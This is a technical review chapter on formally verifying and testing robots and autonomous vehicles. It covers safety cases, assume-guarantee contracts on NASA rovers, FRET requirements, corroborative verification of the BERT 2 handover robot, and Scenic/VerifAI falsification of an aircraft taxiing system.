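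Automation cannot make a weak requirement stronger. The safety case for the mail robot is meant to show that the robot will deliver its mail. One piece of evidence is that the probability of running out of power at any given office is below one half. But there are eight offices, and eight such probabilities can easily add up to near certainty. Another is that there is at least one path on which the robot doesn't get stuck. Both results are correct, but a robot that gets stranded on most days could satisfy both. They are demonstrations, and a real project would set stricter limits, but a safety case shows the same green ticks whether the requirements are weak or strict.

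Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, with only a few requirements each, and that none is yet on the scale of a full industrial application. They expect FDR, PRISM and Isabelle to be the bottleneck, since the running time of the team's own programs grows only in proportion to the number of requirements. Engineers still have to file the Isabelle results by hand. When a check fails, the safety case records the failure without the counterexample, so someone has to go back to the underlying tool to find out what went wrong. RoboStar can generate simulations and tests from the same diagram as its proofs, but the automated route accepts only formal verification results, so for now engineers have to add evidence from simulations and track tests to the safety case separately.

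## NASA's inspection rover: contracts between separately checked components

RoboStar generates proofs, simulations and tests from one set of diagrams. Many robots have no such common source. They may use a neural network for vision, a hand-written planner and a bought-in motor controller. For these robots, engineers can check each component with whichever method suits it and combine the results through contracts, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. An engineer can then use a colleague's result about the vision software without knowing how the colleague obtained it.

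### The composition rule

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, give a rule for components connected in a row. Suppose there are three, with assumptions A1, A2 and A3 and guarantees G1, G2 and G3. Each component keeps its own contract, so whenever its assumption holds, its guarantee will eventually hold. If each guarantee also implies the next assumption,

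G1 → A2 and G2 → A3,

then the whole chain has a contract of its own:

A1 → F G3

F without a number means "at some later moment". In the pedestrian example, the car is driving at 25 miles per hour on a dry road.

- Perception assumes that a pedestrian is in view in daylight. It guarantees a report while the pedestrian is still at least 25 metres ahead.
- Planning assumes such a report and guarantees a brake command within half a second. The car covers 5.6 metres in that time, so the pedestrian is still at least 19.4 metres ahead.
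- Control assumes a brake command with at least 17 metres to spare, and guarantees that the car stops ten feet short. It needs about 16 metres to do so, if the brakes take a quarter of a second to respond.

Both implications hold, so the chain works. If a wet road halves the braking, control needs about 27 metres, and its contract has to assume that distance. A guarantee of 19.4 metres doesn't imply 27, so the rule no longer applies, and the engineers learn this before anyone drives the car. They can require detection at 33 metres or have the car drive more slowly in the rain. If the control team keeps 17 metres and adds "the road is dry" as a separate assumption, the rule fails again, because no other component guarantees a dry road. Someone then has to make the dry road an assumption of the whole chain.

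The word "eventually" weakens the rule. Luckcuck and colleagues chose it because they had no precise timings, but a brake command that comes eventually may come too late. The example uses distances instead of deadlines. Other rules cover one component that feeds several others and several components that feed one. The rule for several components feeding one assumes that an output remains available once produced, which is questionable for the position of a moving car. Contracts must not depend on each other in a circle, and engineers have to apply the rules by hand.

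### From hazards to requirements

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues built a safety case for an inspection rover, starting from a list of hazards. Four specialists from NASA's Ames Research Center and two universities did most of the work. They invented the rover for the study. It explores a square grid indoors, visits the cells that are hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary.

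The first design had seven components. A vision system finds obstacles and an infrared system finds hot cells. A goal-reasoning agent chooses the hottest cell as the next destination, a planner computes routes around the obstacles, and a plan-reasoning agent picks the shortest. The other two components are a battery monitor and a hardware interface.

The team identified 25 hazards. The top two were losing the rover and finishing before it had visited every hot cell. The rover could be lost if its battery ran out, so the team fixed the position of the charging station, which lets the rover always work out whether it can still get back. The analysis also led the team to add an eighth component, which rejects contradictory maps, such as one with an obstacle on the charging station. The original aim of visiting every hot cell proved unrealistic because obstacles might enclose one, so the final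 requirement covers only the hot cells the rover can reach.

This produced three system-level requirements: the rover must not run out of battery, must not hit an obstacle, and must visit every reachable hot cell. Including the more detailed requirements beneath them, there were 28 in total.

The team wrote all 28 requirements in FRET, NASA's requirements tool. A FRET sentence has fixed slots for the mode, the triggering condition, the component, the timing and the response. The battery requirement became "Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0". FRET produces a temporal formula, a diagram and an explanation from each sentence, and a companion tool turns the formulas into contracts. Seven requirements needed a logic that can make statements about every member of a set, such as every hot cell or every candidate route. FRET could not express these seven directly, so the team wrote placeholders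 and replaced them in the contracts.

Writing requirements in FRET's fixed slots brings out distinctions that are easy to miss in ordinary English. For example, one requirement is that the rover choose the charging station whenever the recharge flag is set to true. The FRET version begins "if recharge", which applies only when the flag changes from false to true. If the flag stays true for a second step, the rover could switch its destination to a hot cell without violating the formal requirement. Bourbouh and colleagues found that many seemingly straightforward sentences raised similar questions, which FRET's explanations helped to settle.

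### What the team proved

The team drew the architecture in Simulink, a tool for block diagrams, and used NASA's CoCoSim tool to translate it for Kind 2, a model checker. They then used Kind 2 to check whether the system-level requirements followed from the components' contracts. The team also checked two components in detail, using Kind 2 for the goal-reasoning agent and Event-B, a method based on set theory and proof, for route planning.

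| System-level requirement | What the team proved | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Never run out of battery | The requirement follows from the contracts of the battery monitor and the interface | Whether a real battery drains as the model assumes |
| Never hit an obstacle | The planner never produces a route through a known obstacle, on a grid of any size | The requirement as a whole, because the team had no model of the vision system |
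| Visit every reachable hot cell | The requirement holds on grids of 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 cells | Larger grids |

The battery proof took less than 20 seconds. The third requirement was much harder to check because the rover repeatedly chooses a goal, moves and chooses again, and the model checker has to follow this loop. In a poster by Bourbouh and colleagues, the check took 9.08 hours for a grid of 16 cells and produced no answer after two days for a grid of 25. Event-B avoided this problem because its proof covers grids in general, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

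None of the tools could check certain requirements, such as the requirement that the rover's estimate of its position match its real position. Everything else depends on this, and only a physical test could check it.

The paper reports ambiguous requirements, limitations of the tools and changes that made the design easier to verify, but it doesn't list faults that the proofs uncovered. The design changes included replacing pairs of coordinates with single cell numbers and making the battery level a visible output. A team that has already built its rover could not easily make such changes.

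The safety case combines the results in AdvoCATE, a NASA tool that generates the argument's outline from the hazards and requirements. For the battery, the argument rests on four claims: the formal requirement matches the English one, CoCoSim is trustworthy, the descriptions of the design in the different tools agree, and the proof is valid. The third claim is the hardest to support because, where no automatic check existed, people compared the AdvoCATE, Simulink, Kind 2 and Event-B versions by eye. Luckcuck and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, later noted that the Event-B proof was about a simplified planner, not the Simulink one, and so may have lost accuracy. If the reviewers missed a difference, the safety case would contain valid proofs about two different planners.

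### Two more rovers

A year earlier, *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) had combined verification methods without joining their results. The team added an agent that makes its own decisions to a simulation of NASA's Mars rover, since a message to Mars takes 4 to 24 minutes. The simulated rover patrols four locations, skips any with high radiation and must keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

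Cardoso and colleagues used a model checker for the agent, the program verifier Dafny for how it interprets its surroundings, and CSP for messages to the wheels, arm and mast. Runtime monitors then compared the running simulation with the formal models. For example, the Dafny model classes conditions as fine if wind and radiation are both below 5, and a monitor checked that the simulation did the same. They did not link the results from these tools, leaving that to future work. The missing link matters because they proved that after a command to go to location A, the agent eventually *believes* it is at A, but whether it is there depends on other components.

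Luckcuck and colleagues applied their contracts to a third rover, which measures radiation at 12 points in a simulated nuclear waste store. They divided its software into four parts, then reviewed the code that estimates position, model-checked the decision-making agent, proved the radiation classifier correct by hand and tested navigation in 47 simulated runs.

The contract for navigation requires the rover to arrive where the agent sent it. On average it stopped 21.4 centimetres away, and Luckcuck and colleagues concluded that the component met its contract because they had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres. But the worst run ended 43 centimetres away. In the logic, the contract is a guarantee about every run, and an average within tolerance doesn't establish that. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, which is impossible. With a best run of 8 centimetres and a worst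 of 43, it can't be much below 4 centimetres.

Contracts can also differ from the requirements they are meant to satisfy. The written requirements for this rover require it to inspect every point unless it finds "red" radiation. Under the agent's contract, it also returns home at "orange", so it could leave points uninspected without ever finding red. That may be sensible caution, but it does not match the requirement, and the composition rule does not detect the mismatch because it only compares contracts with one another.

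### A pilot with a contract

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, extended the method to cover a human pilot, who works with a software copilot in an air taxi. Tall buildings can make satellite positioning unreliable, so the copilot compares it with two other position sensors. If it finds a problem, it warns the pilot and recommends a replacement, and the pilot decides whether to switch.

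The model represents the pilot as a component that guarantees an answer of "agree" or "disagree" one time step after each warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose such requirements on a human. They treat the guarantee as a description of expected behaviour, to be tested with real pilots in a simulator, and note that the display could enforce some rules by disabling buttons. From the pilot's and copilot's contracts, they proved nine properties of the team. One is that if the pilot rejects a warning about the sensor in use, the copilot does not switch to another sensor.

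The team then translated the copilot's program into a model checker's language and ran 50 queries about its behaviour. The whole exercise turned up nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation and two in the requirements. One design error closely resembles the fault in RoboStar's pod. The rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle went past its maximum. Another design error showed the value of comparing a component with its contract. The contract required the copilot to check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it, but the program skipped the check.

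The proofs assume that the pilot always answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left the case where a busy pilot misses a warning for future work, although it is one of the more likely ways for such a team to fail.

### Translation errors and missing interactions

The air-taxi study shows that automatic translation still needs review. Its translator gave a variable the wrong type, and the model checker then "proved" properties that should have failed. The team noticed because the proofs finished suspiciously fast. Some requirements also had no exact equivalent in the second tool, so the team checked the closest version it could write.

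A contract covers only what passes through a component's declared inputs and outputs. Suppose a planner's long calculations drain the battery that the wheels need. Each component could meet its contract while the rover comes to a halt, because nobody listed electricity among the planner's inputs. A delay between a command and its effect caused a real problem of this sort in the air taxi. The copilot detected no change, so it gave the command again. The designers had to see this behaviour before they could fix it by having the copilot remember its last command.

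Runtime monitors can catch some of these cases. Luckcuck and colleagues generate monitors automatically from their contracts. These monitors check guarantees but not assumptions, because another component's guarantee usually covers each assumption. Assumptions about the outside world, such as a dry road, aren't covered this way, so Luckcuck and colleagues propose adding monitors for them.

### When guarantees are only probable

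The composition rule deals in statements that are always true, but a learned vision system offers at best a high success rate. Suppose that perception, planning and control each break their guarantee in at most 1% of encounters with a pedestrian. The chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of the three:

P(at least one fails) ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03

The contracts therefore guarantee only 97% for the chain, by the union bound, which holds however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the exact figure is 0.99³, or 97.03%, barely above the bound. At 97% per encounter, the car has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent encounters without a failure. To guarantee 99% for the chain, each component would have to reach about 99.67%. The rates must also hold for the inputs each component will receive in use. A planner that succeeds 99%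 of the time on accurate reports may do worse on the reports that real perception software produces.

In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) gave engineers a better way to write such requirements by adding a slot for probability to FRET. For example, a requirement can now state that during automatic take-off, the sensor software shall detect an obstruction on the runway at the next time step with probability above 0.99.

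Mavridou and colleagues place the slot so that the probability applies only to the detection, which means a detector that never works fails the requirement. If the probability applied to the whole sentence, "if there is an obstruction, the software detects it", and obstructions occurred on one flight in 1,000, the sentence would be true on 99.9% of flights and the useless detector would pass. The researchers also added a "whenever" condition that applies for as long as something is true, which removes the problem with the rover's recharge flag.

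The extended FRET could express 334 of the 391 requirements collected, or 85%. These included all 21 from an aviation company's system for automatic taxiing, take-off and landing, which uses learned sensors. Agreeing on the meaning of those 21 took about 30 hours of discussion with the company. The English version of one specifies a detection probability greater than "0.99%", while the formal version specifies more than 99.99%. The English figure is presumably a mistake, but only someone who knew the intended value could correct it.

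Precise requirements for the parts don't guarantee that the whole will meet its own requirement. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies FRET to a robot that helps people to dress, notes that its links between parent and child requirements serve only to organise them. An engineer could place three 99% requirements under a 99% parent requirement, and the link would not show that the three combined could fall below 99%.

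### Language models as translators

People still have to turn ordinary prose into structured sentences or formulas, and language models could take over much of that work. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, using 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. When asked directly, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced a correct formula for only 49 of them (44%). It identified 98.5% of the basic facts, such as "GPS signal restored", but often combined them wrongly. Ma and colleagues then had a model break each requirement into nested parts and used fixed rules to assemble the formula, which raised accuracy to 88.4%.

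The examples suggest that the scoring is uncertain too. One requirement is that a navigation system average two sensors "unless" it switches to a single sensor or the GPS signal returns. The reference answer uses the logical operator "until", which in this logic requires one of those exceptions to occur eventually. A system that correctly averaged both sensors forever, without GPS ever returning, would violate the reference formula. GPT-4o's answer, which was marked wrong, required averaging while neither exception applied, which is a reasonable reading of the English.

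In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 15 requirements from real documents, had each model translate each requirement five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that general-purpose models, without special training, are now good enough to use in practice as assistants whose work people check. One of their measures, the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct.

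Structured language can make the checking easier, because an engineer who cannot read a temporal formula can still read "if recharge" and ask what happens on the second step. Mavridou and colleagues also report that in one of their projects, translating prose into FRET's language first gave more accurate formulas than going straight to logic. They cite another study in which intermediate steps brought gains of 18–43%, but it concerned translation between programming languages. Yan and colleagues have engineers fill in RoboStar's templates by hand because they consider direct translation by language models too inaccurate.

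## The BERT 2 handover robot: reconciling proof, simulation and experiment

Contracts join results about different components. Engineers face a different problem when several methods give conflicting results for the same requirement. If a model checker gives a robot a success rate of 100% and a simulator gives it 80%, at least one of them is wrong. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) use such disagreements to find errors, an approach they call corroborative verification and validation. Engineers look for the cause of the disagreement, correct the model, requirement or tool at fault, and repeat the checks until the results agree or the project runs out of resources.

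The approach was tried on BERT 2, a humanoid robot with only an upper body, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. BERT 2 helps a person assemble a table by handing over objects such as the legs. At a signal from the person, the robot picks up the object, holds it out and says it is ready. The person replies, looks at the object, takes hold of it and pulls gently. The robot lets go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze, hand position and pull within a time limit.

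The main requirement is that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or 60% for a research prototype. Webster and colleagues compared success rates because a yes-or-no result could hide important differences between the models.

### Realism and coverage

Webster and colleagues used three methods: the probabilistic model checker PRISM, a physics simulator running the robot's own control code, and trials with people. More realistic methods can examine a smaller share of the possible behaviours. They call this share coverability.

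PRISM can examine every state of its model. The final version had 15,623 states, and PRISM took about 40 seconds to build it and 0.05 seconds to calculate the success rate. But the model leaves out weights, shapes and friction. The simulator includes these, but a simulated handover took 69 seconds on average, so running 500 in a row would take almost ten hours and still cover only a sample of what could happen. Trials include physical details that nobody thought to model, but they require volunteers, ethical approval and a working robot.

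### Three different answers

The PRISM model has about 300 lines of code, with separate modules for the person, the robot, its sensors and the passing of time. Webster and colleagues assumed that the person always cooperates. They had no measurements of the sensors' accuracy, so they guessed that each sensor reads correctly 95% of the time. PRISM then calculated a success rate of 99.9995%.

The rate is so high because the modelled robot can keep reading its sensors until all three confirm that the person is ready. In one round of readings, all three are correct with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, so a round fails about one time in seven. If the rounds are independent, six in a row fail with probability 0.1426⁶, or about eight in a million. PRISM does this kind of calculation over every path through the model, including the timing, and gave about five failures in a million.

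The success rate was much lower in simulation, at 80 out of 100 runs. In early runs, Webster and colleagues had seen the object fall from the robot's hand as it grasped or carried it. The formal model could not represent a dropped object. Their first automatic check would also have missed such drops, because it started only once the sensors had confirmed that the person was ready. They rewrote the check to start when the robot grasps the object.

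However, the problem occurred more often in simulation than on the real robot. When the real robot picked up and carried the object 100 times with nobody taking it, the object was dropped only three times. The simulator had used default values for properties such as the object's inertia.

Ten volunteers, eight of whom worked in robotics or were studying it, then took part in trials. Each practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, then attempted ten more. Of these 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The gaze sensor never failed, but the robot dropped the object twice, failed to register the person's pull seven times, and failed to register their hand on the object three times.

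### Correcting the models

Webster and colleagues first corrected the simulator. They replaced the default physical values with realistic ones and made the simulated tracking system lose the object in 3.1% of readings. They also let the simulated person pull more gently, lowering the minimum force from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error until the simulated failure rate was close to that in the experiments. In 500 new simulations, 439 handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

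In one of the 500 simulated trials, the robot's control program crashed because its motion planner didn't respond in time and the program had no code to handle that. This may be the study's most useful finding, because a programmer can fix a defect this specific. The formal model didn't represent planner failures, and if the true rate is one in 500, a set of 100 trials has an 82% chance of missing the crash. Webster and colleagues sensibly counted it, while acknowledging that the load on the computer running the simulation might have caused it, in which case the real robot might never crash this way.

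The formal model was harder to correct. Even with the sensor failure rates from the trials, it gave a success rate of almost 100%, because it applied those rates to each reading instead of each handover and then let the robot try again. The rate for missed pulls, for example, was seven in 98 handovers. Trying again helps little if the person is pulling too gently, because the next reading will probably miss the pull too. Webster and colleagues changed the model so that each sensor produces only one result per handover, and the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped objects lowered it to 88.2%, and adding the software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

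| Cause of failure | Trials with volunteers | Simulation after tuning | Probability of avoiding it in the formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software crash | 0 of 100 | 1 of 500 | 0.998 |
| Dropped object | 2 of 100 | 8 of 499 | 0.98 |
| Pull not registered | 7 of 98 | 32 of 491 | 0.929 |
| Hand position not registered | 3 of 98 | 21 of 491 | 0.969 |
| **Successful handovers** | **88 of 100** | **439 of 500** | **0.880** |

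A handover in the final model succeeds if it avoids all four failures, so anyone can reproduce PRISM's answer by multiplying the last column:

0.998 × 0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 = 0.880

### What the agreement is worth

Webster and colleagues report an average of 87.9% ± 0.1%. They conclude that the robot meets the 60% requirement but not the 95% one, and that the agreement between methods justifies more confidence in this conclusion than any single method would. They are right about both requirements, but the agreement adds very little confidence.

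The failure rates in the formal model came from the trials, so the model could hardly avoid reproducing the trial result. Without the software crash, its success rate is

98/100 × 91/98 × 95/98 = 0.882.

Of the 98 handovers that got past the grasping stage in the trials, ten failed because of a sensor and 88 succeeded. The remaining difference of 0.2 percentage points comes from multiplying the probabilities, which allows for two sensors failing in the same handover. That never happened in the trials. The software crash didn't happen in the trials either, but including it lowered the model's figure to 88.0%, so the final match is partly luck.

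The simulator's results were a little freer to differ from the trial results, because changing the range of pulling forces does not fix the number of failures exactly. But Webster and colleagues adjusted the simulator after seeing the trial results. It also produced fewer dropped objects and missed pulls than the trials but more hand-position errors, so some of its errors cancel out. The researchers acknowledge that the overall match makes the simulator look more accurate than it is.

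Tuning a model to test data is reasonable because it can show that known faults account for the observed failures, and it gives engineers a model they can use for new questions. To confirm the model, though, they need data that wasn't used in the tuning. For example, if engineers fixed the pressure sensor completely, the other three factors would give a success rate of 94.8%, still just short of the factory requirement. New trials with a better sensor could prove this prediction wrong. Engineers can also act on a model and test the result. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes underwater vehicles that collected data from sensor networks using plans generated from a model. In a real-world trial, these plans did better than existing hand-designed ones.

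The "± 0.1%" is only the spread of three figures, two of which Webster and colleagues had fitted to the third. The statistical uncertainty is far larger. For a success rate p in n independent trials, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard formula that *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) also uses for robot results, runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 88 successes in 100 trials, the formula gives a range of about 80% to 93%. Both requirements lie outside this range, so the trials are enough on their own to support the verdict. One crash in 500 simulations is weak evidence of the crash rate, which by the same formula could be anywhere from about one in 2,800 to one in 90.

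The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. Two of BERT 2's ten volunteers accounted for seven of the twelve failures. Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of robotics experience or of practice during the trials, but people can differ in other ways, such as how hard they pull. The volunteers' scores vary nearly twice as much as expected from independent trials, although with only ten people this could be due to chance. Allowing for the extra variation widens the interval to roughly 77% to 94%, which still just excludes 95%. The interval also applies only to people like these volunteers, who had practised and wanted the handover to work.

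Webster and colleagues leave such intervals to future work and rightly point out that the intervals do not measure the models' accuracy. A hundred trials is a lot for this field. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), most studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials.

### Using trial data without forcing agreement

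More recent methods include the uncertainty in the model. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces each estimated probability with an interval, because the estimate depends on which data the engineers collected. BERT 2's pressure sensor would then have a failure rate between 3.5% and 14% instead of exactly 7.1%. With Wilson intervals for all four failure rates, the model's success rate ranges from about 72% to 95%, which summarises what the model can establish much more accurately than the single figure of 88.0%. This range is wider than the one from counting successes directly because it allows every rate to be at its worst at once.

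Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check against separate data. They use one set of runs to build a model with intervals, and use PRISM to find the worst-case success rate. Then they collect new runs in the setting where the system will operate and calculate the probability that the true rates there lie inside the model's intervals.

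In a simulated navigation task, this probability was typically 65% to 78% when the setting had not changed. It was zero in all ten settings where Peper and colleagues had shifted the errors in the robot's estimates, though they left out smaller shifts that they could not classify. The method is cautious, since in the unchanged setting the model guaranteed a success rate of only 58%, while the system succeeded in every run.

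A simulator can also be useful without matching reality. Badithela and colleagues give each real trial a simulated twin with the same object in the same position, and then run many more simulations. In the simpler version of their method, the estimate of the real success rate is

average of (real − simulated) over the pairs + average of the extra simulations.

Suppose that 88 of 100 real handovers succeed, 80 of their 100 simulated counterparts succeed, and 81% of 1,000 further simulations succeed. In the paired runs, the simulator underestimates the success rate by 8 percentage points. Adding these to the 81% gives an estimated real success rate of 89%, without having to tune the simulator to remove the bias.

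The extra simulations make the estimate more precise only if the simulator tends to fail in the same situations as the robot. Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 pairs of real and simulated trials. The method saved more than 25% of the real trials needed for the same precision when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, but none when the correlation was about zero. Engineers who rely on simulation before taking a car to a test track also need to know whether their simulator tends to fail in the same situations as the car.

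### The other requirements

Webster and colleagues sought agreement only on the success rate. They also checked seven other requirements, without trying to resolve the differences.

One requirement was that the robot hand over the object if the person is ready. It did so in all 446 simulations that tested this, but in only 88 of 98 experimental trials, and the formal model gave 88%. The simulator's automatic check counted the person as ready only if the sensors had reported it, so a sensor that missed the person's pull couldn't count against the robot. The engineers would need to correct the requirement before tuning any model.

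The reverse requirement, that the robot must not hand over the object if the person isn't ready, matters more for safety. PRISM gave a probability of 100% that the robot meets it. But the volunteers were ready in every trial, so the trials never tested it. The trials also produced no false reports of readiness, so Webster and colleagues set the rate of such reports to zero in the formal model. The person in the model also always cooperates. The proof is therefore almost no guide to what would happen if someone were distracted while the robot held out a heavy object.

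The methods also differed in which requirements they could check. The robot exceeded its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations. This is a real defect, but the formal model did not include speeds and so could not reveal it. Another limit applies when the robot's hand is within 10 centimetres of the person. The simulated person never came that close, so only the trials tested this limit, and the robot passed all 90 that gave a result.

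### Looking for tests that could fail

*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more demanding version of the approach for driverless cars. It notes that the BERT 2 study used "corroborate" in its everyday sense, meaning that consistent results support each other. The philosopher Karl Popper used the word for a claim that has survived an attempt to refute it. By that standard, BERT 2's final agreement corroborates very little, because nobody then ran a test that the tuned models could have failed.

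Schwammberger and colleagues propose using proofs to help engineers choose simulation tests. A proof usually covers one property and depends on assumptions about the road and the traffic. They suggest running simulations at the limits of those assumptions, at the limits of the starting conditions that the proof covers, and where separately proved properties call for conflicting actions. Simulations can in turn help engineers choose a representative formal model to start from.

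Britain's Highway Code, for example, tells drivers not to join a road until there is a gap large enough to do so safely. Schwammberger and colleagues express a safe gap as free space at least as long as the car:

free ∧ ℓ ≥ size of the car

An engineer might prove that a car joins the road only when this formula holds. A simulation would then test the formula at its limit, with a gap exactly as long as the car and a van approaching quickly from behind. If the car pulled out and the van hit it, the proof would still be valid, but the engineer would learn that the formula needs to include the speed of other traffic.

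Simulation can also check several rules at once. A car turning left must signal, give way to crossing pedestrians and stay behind any cyclist at the junction. Engineers might prove separately that the car obeys each rule, then check a recording of a simulated turn against all of them. This could expose a case where obeying one rule leads the car to break another. Schwammberger and colleagues set out a plan but report no results, and they leave physical testing for later.

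### A later trial with a swarm

An undated student dissertation, *Verification and Validation of an Autonomous Warehouse Inspection Robot*, combines simulation and probabilistic model checking in a similar way. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) report a fuller trial, with real robots, in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*. Five robots fetched carriers in a mock cloakroom 3.7 metres square. One safety requirement was that no robot enter a marked zone in front of the fire exit.

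Abeywickrama and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one that used the real robots' code, and five physical trials, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built PRISM models from the averaged simulation data. Every method showed that the robots broke the rule. But a robot was in the zone for an average of 73 seconds in the physical trials, compared with 46 in the detailed simulation. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds, compared with 11.

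Abeywickrama and colleagues report no attempt to tune the simulators to these results. The physical trials therefore independently confirm the simulators' finding, which BERT 2's trials could not do for its tuned models, even though the numbers match less well than BERT 2's did. The PRISM results add less because they come from the simulation data. The finding was also easy to get right, because the robots moved at random and apparently could not detect the exit. One proposed remedy is to install a beacon that would let them detect and avoid it.

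It remains unclear how much of the difference in times is due to chance. Abeywickrama and colleagues judged that running enough physical trials to find out would cost too much. The cameras also lost track of robots for 10% to 21% of the recorded time, for example when a robot was underneath a carrier.

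## VerifAI and Scenic: one scenario program from simulation to the test track

Schwammberger and colleagues wanted simulation tests that a driverless car might well fail, but they did not build a tool to find them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, already had two such tools: Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios, and VerifAI, a toolkit that runs simulations from a Scenic program and searches for ones that break a specification. The group and its industrial partners published two trials in 2020. In one, they used VerifAI to test software that steers an aircraft along a runway. In the other, they repeated simulated test cases with a real car on a track, which let them measure the reality gap.

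### Scenarios with built-in chance

Writing every test by hand is slow. Random generation is faster, but placing a dozen cars at random produces scenes with cars facing sideways or overlapping, as Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scenic*. A Scenic program fixes the features that matter and randomizes the others with stated probabilities. It therefore defines a probability distribution over scenes (arrangements of objects at one moment) and over what the moving objects do next.

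The program below is a simplified version of the one for the track test. In it, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The text after each # sign is a comment.

```
ego = Car at 38.6 @ 183.9,              # the car under test, at a fixed map position
    with behavior DriveTo(40 @ 225.2)   # its destination, round the corner
ped = Pedestrian at 19.8 @ 225.7,       # the pedestrian, also at a fixed position
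    with behavior Hesitate,             # walk, pause, walk on
    with startDelay Range(7, 15),       # seconds before setting off
    with walkDistance Range(4, 7),      # metres walked before the pause
    with hesitateTime Range(1, 3)       # length of the pause in seconds
```

Range(7, 15) makes every value between 7 and 15 equally likely. To produce a test, Scenic draws one value from each of the three ranges. Half of the tests will have a delay of more than 11 seconds, and a third will have the pedestrian pause within 5 metres, so one test in six will have both.

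Engineers can narrow the distribution with requirements. If a draw breaks a requirement, Scenic discards it and draws again. By default, objects must not overlap, must lie within the mapped area and must be visible from the car under test. A soft requirement has to hold only some of the time, for instance that the pedestrian can see the car in at least half of the scenes. Other requirements apply to a whole simulation. Scenic discards any run that breaks them, so a success rate covers only the runs that remain.

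Behaviour can involve chance too. One of Fremont and colleagues' examples is a driver who brakes when a pedestrian comes within a certain distance. Scenic picks that distance at random once, between 4 and 7 metres, but varies the braking strength slightly at every step. Engineers can also interrupt a behaviour without rewriting it, for example to make a car stop suddenly for five seconds. The driving library does not depend on any one simulator, and Fremont and colleagues ran the same program in two.

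### Scoring runs by how nearly they fail

The search for a run that breaks a specification is called falsification. A simple pass or fail is a poor guide for this search, because a car that misses a pedestrian by a centimetre passes just like one that misses by 20 metres. VerifAI therefore gives each run a score, ρ, known as its robustness. The score is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it breaks it, and its size is the margin. If the specification is that the car always stays more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, then

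ρ = (smallest distance during the run) − 2.5.

VerifAI can use the scores to choose the next test. One method, cross-entropy sampling, draws a batch of tests, shifts the probabilities towards the values that scored lowest, and repeats. This concentrates the tests where the system fails, so the proportion of failures no longer estimates how often the system would fail under the original program. Engineers need ordinary random draws to estimate that rate.

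VerifAI records the parameters and score of every run in a table, so engineers can look for patterns among the failures. They can then write a narrower Scenic program that produces more cases of the same kind, for further tests or as training data. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced the toolkit with separate small examples of these uses. The runway study was the first to apply all of them to one industrial system.

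### TaxiNet: keeping an aircraft on the centreline

TaxiNet was an experimental Boeing system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network used images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A hand-written controller used these estimates to steer. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing's team did not tell the Berkeley testers which images it had used to train the network, so they had no hints about its weak points.

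Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In many tests, though, it started up to 8 metres away, so the researchers gave it ten seconds to get there. If c is its distance from the centreline, the specification is

F≤10 G (c ≤ 1.5),

which means that at some moment within the first ten seconds, the aircraft comes within 1.5 metres and stays there for the rest of the run. The score works out as 1.5 minus the greatest distance after the tenth second. An aircraft that strays no more than 1.2 metres after that scores 0.3, and one that strays 4 metres scores −2.5.

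The Scenic program varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the starting position, which could be up to 2,000 metres along the runway. The aircraft could point up to 30 degrees off the correct heading. In more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, TaxiNet met the specification 55.2% of the time. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

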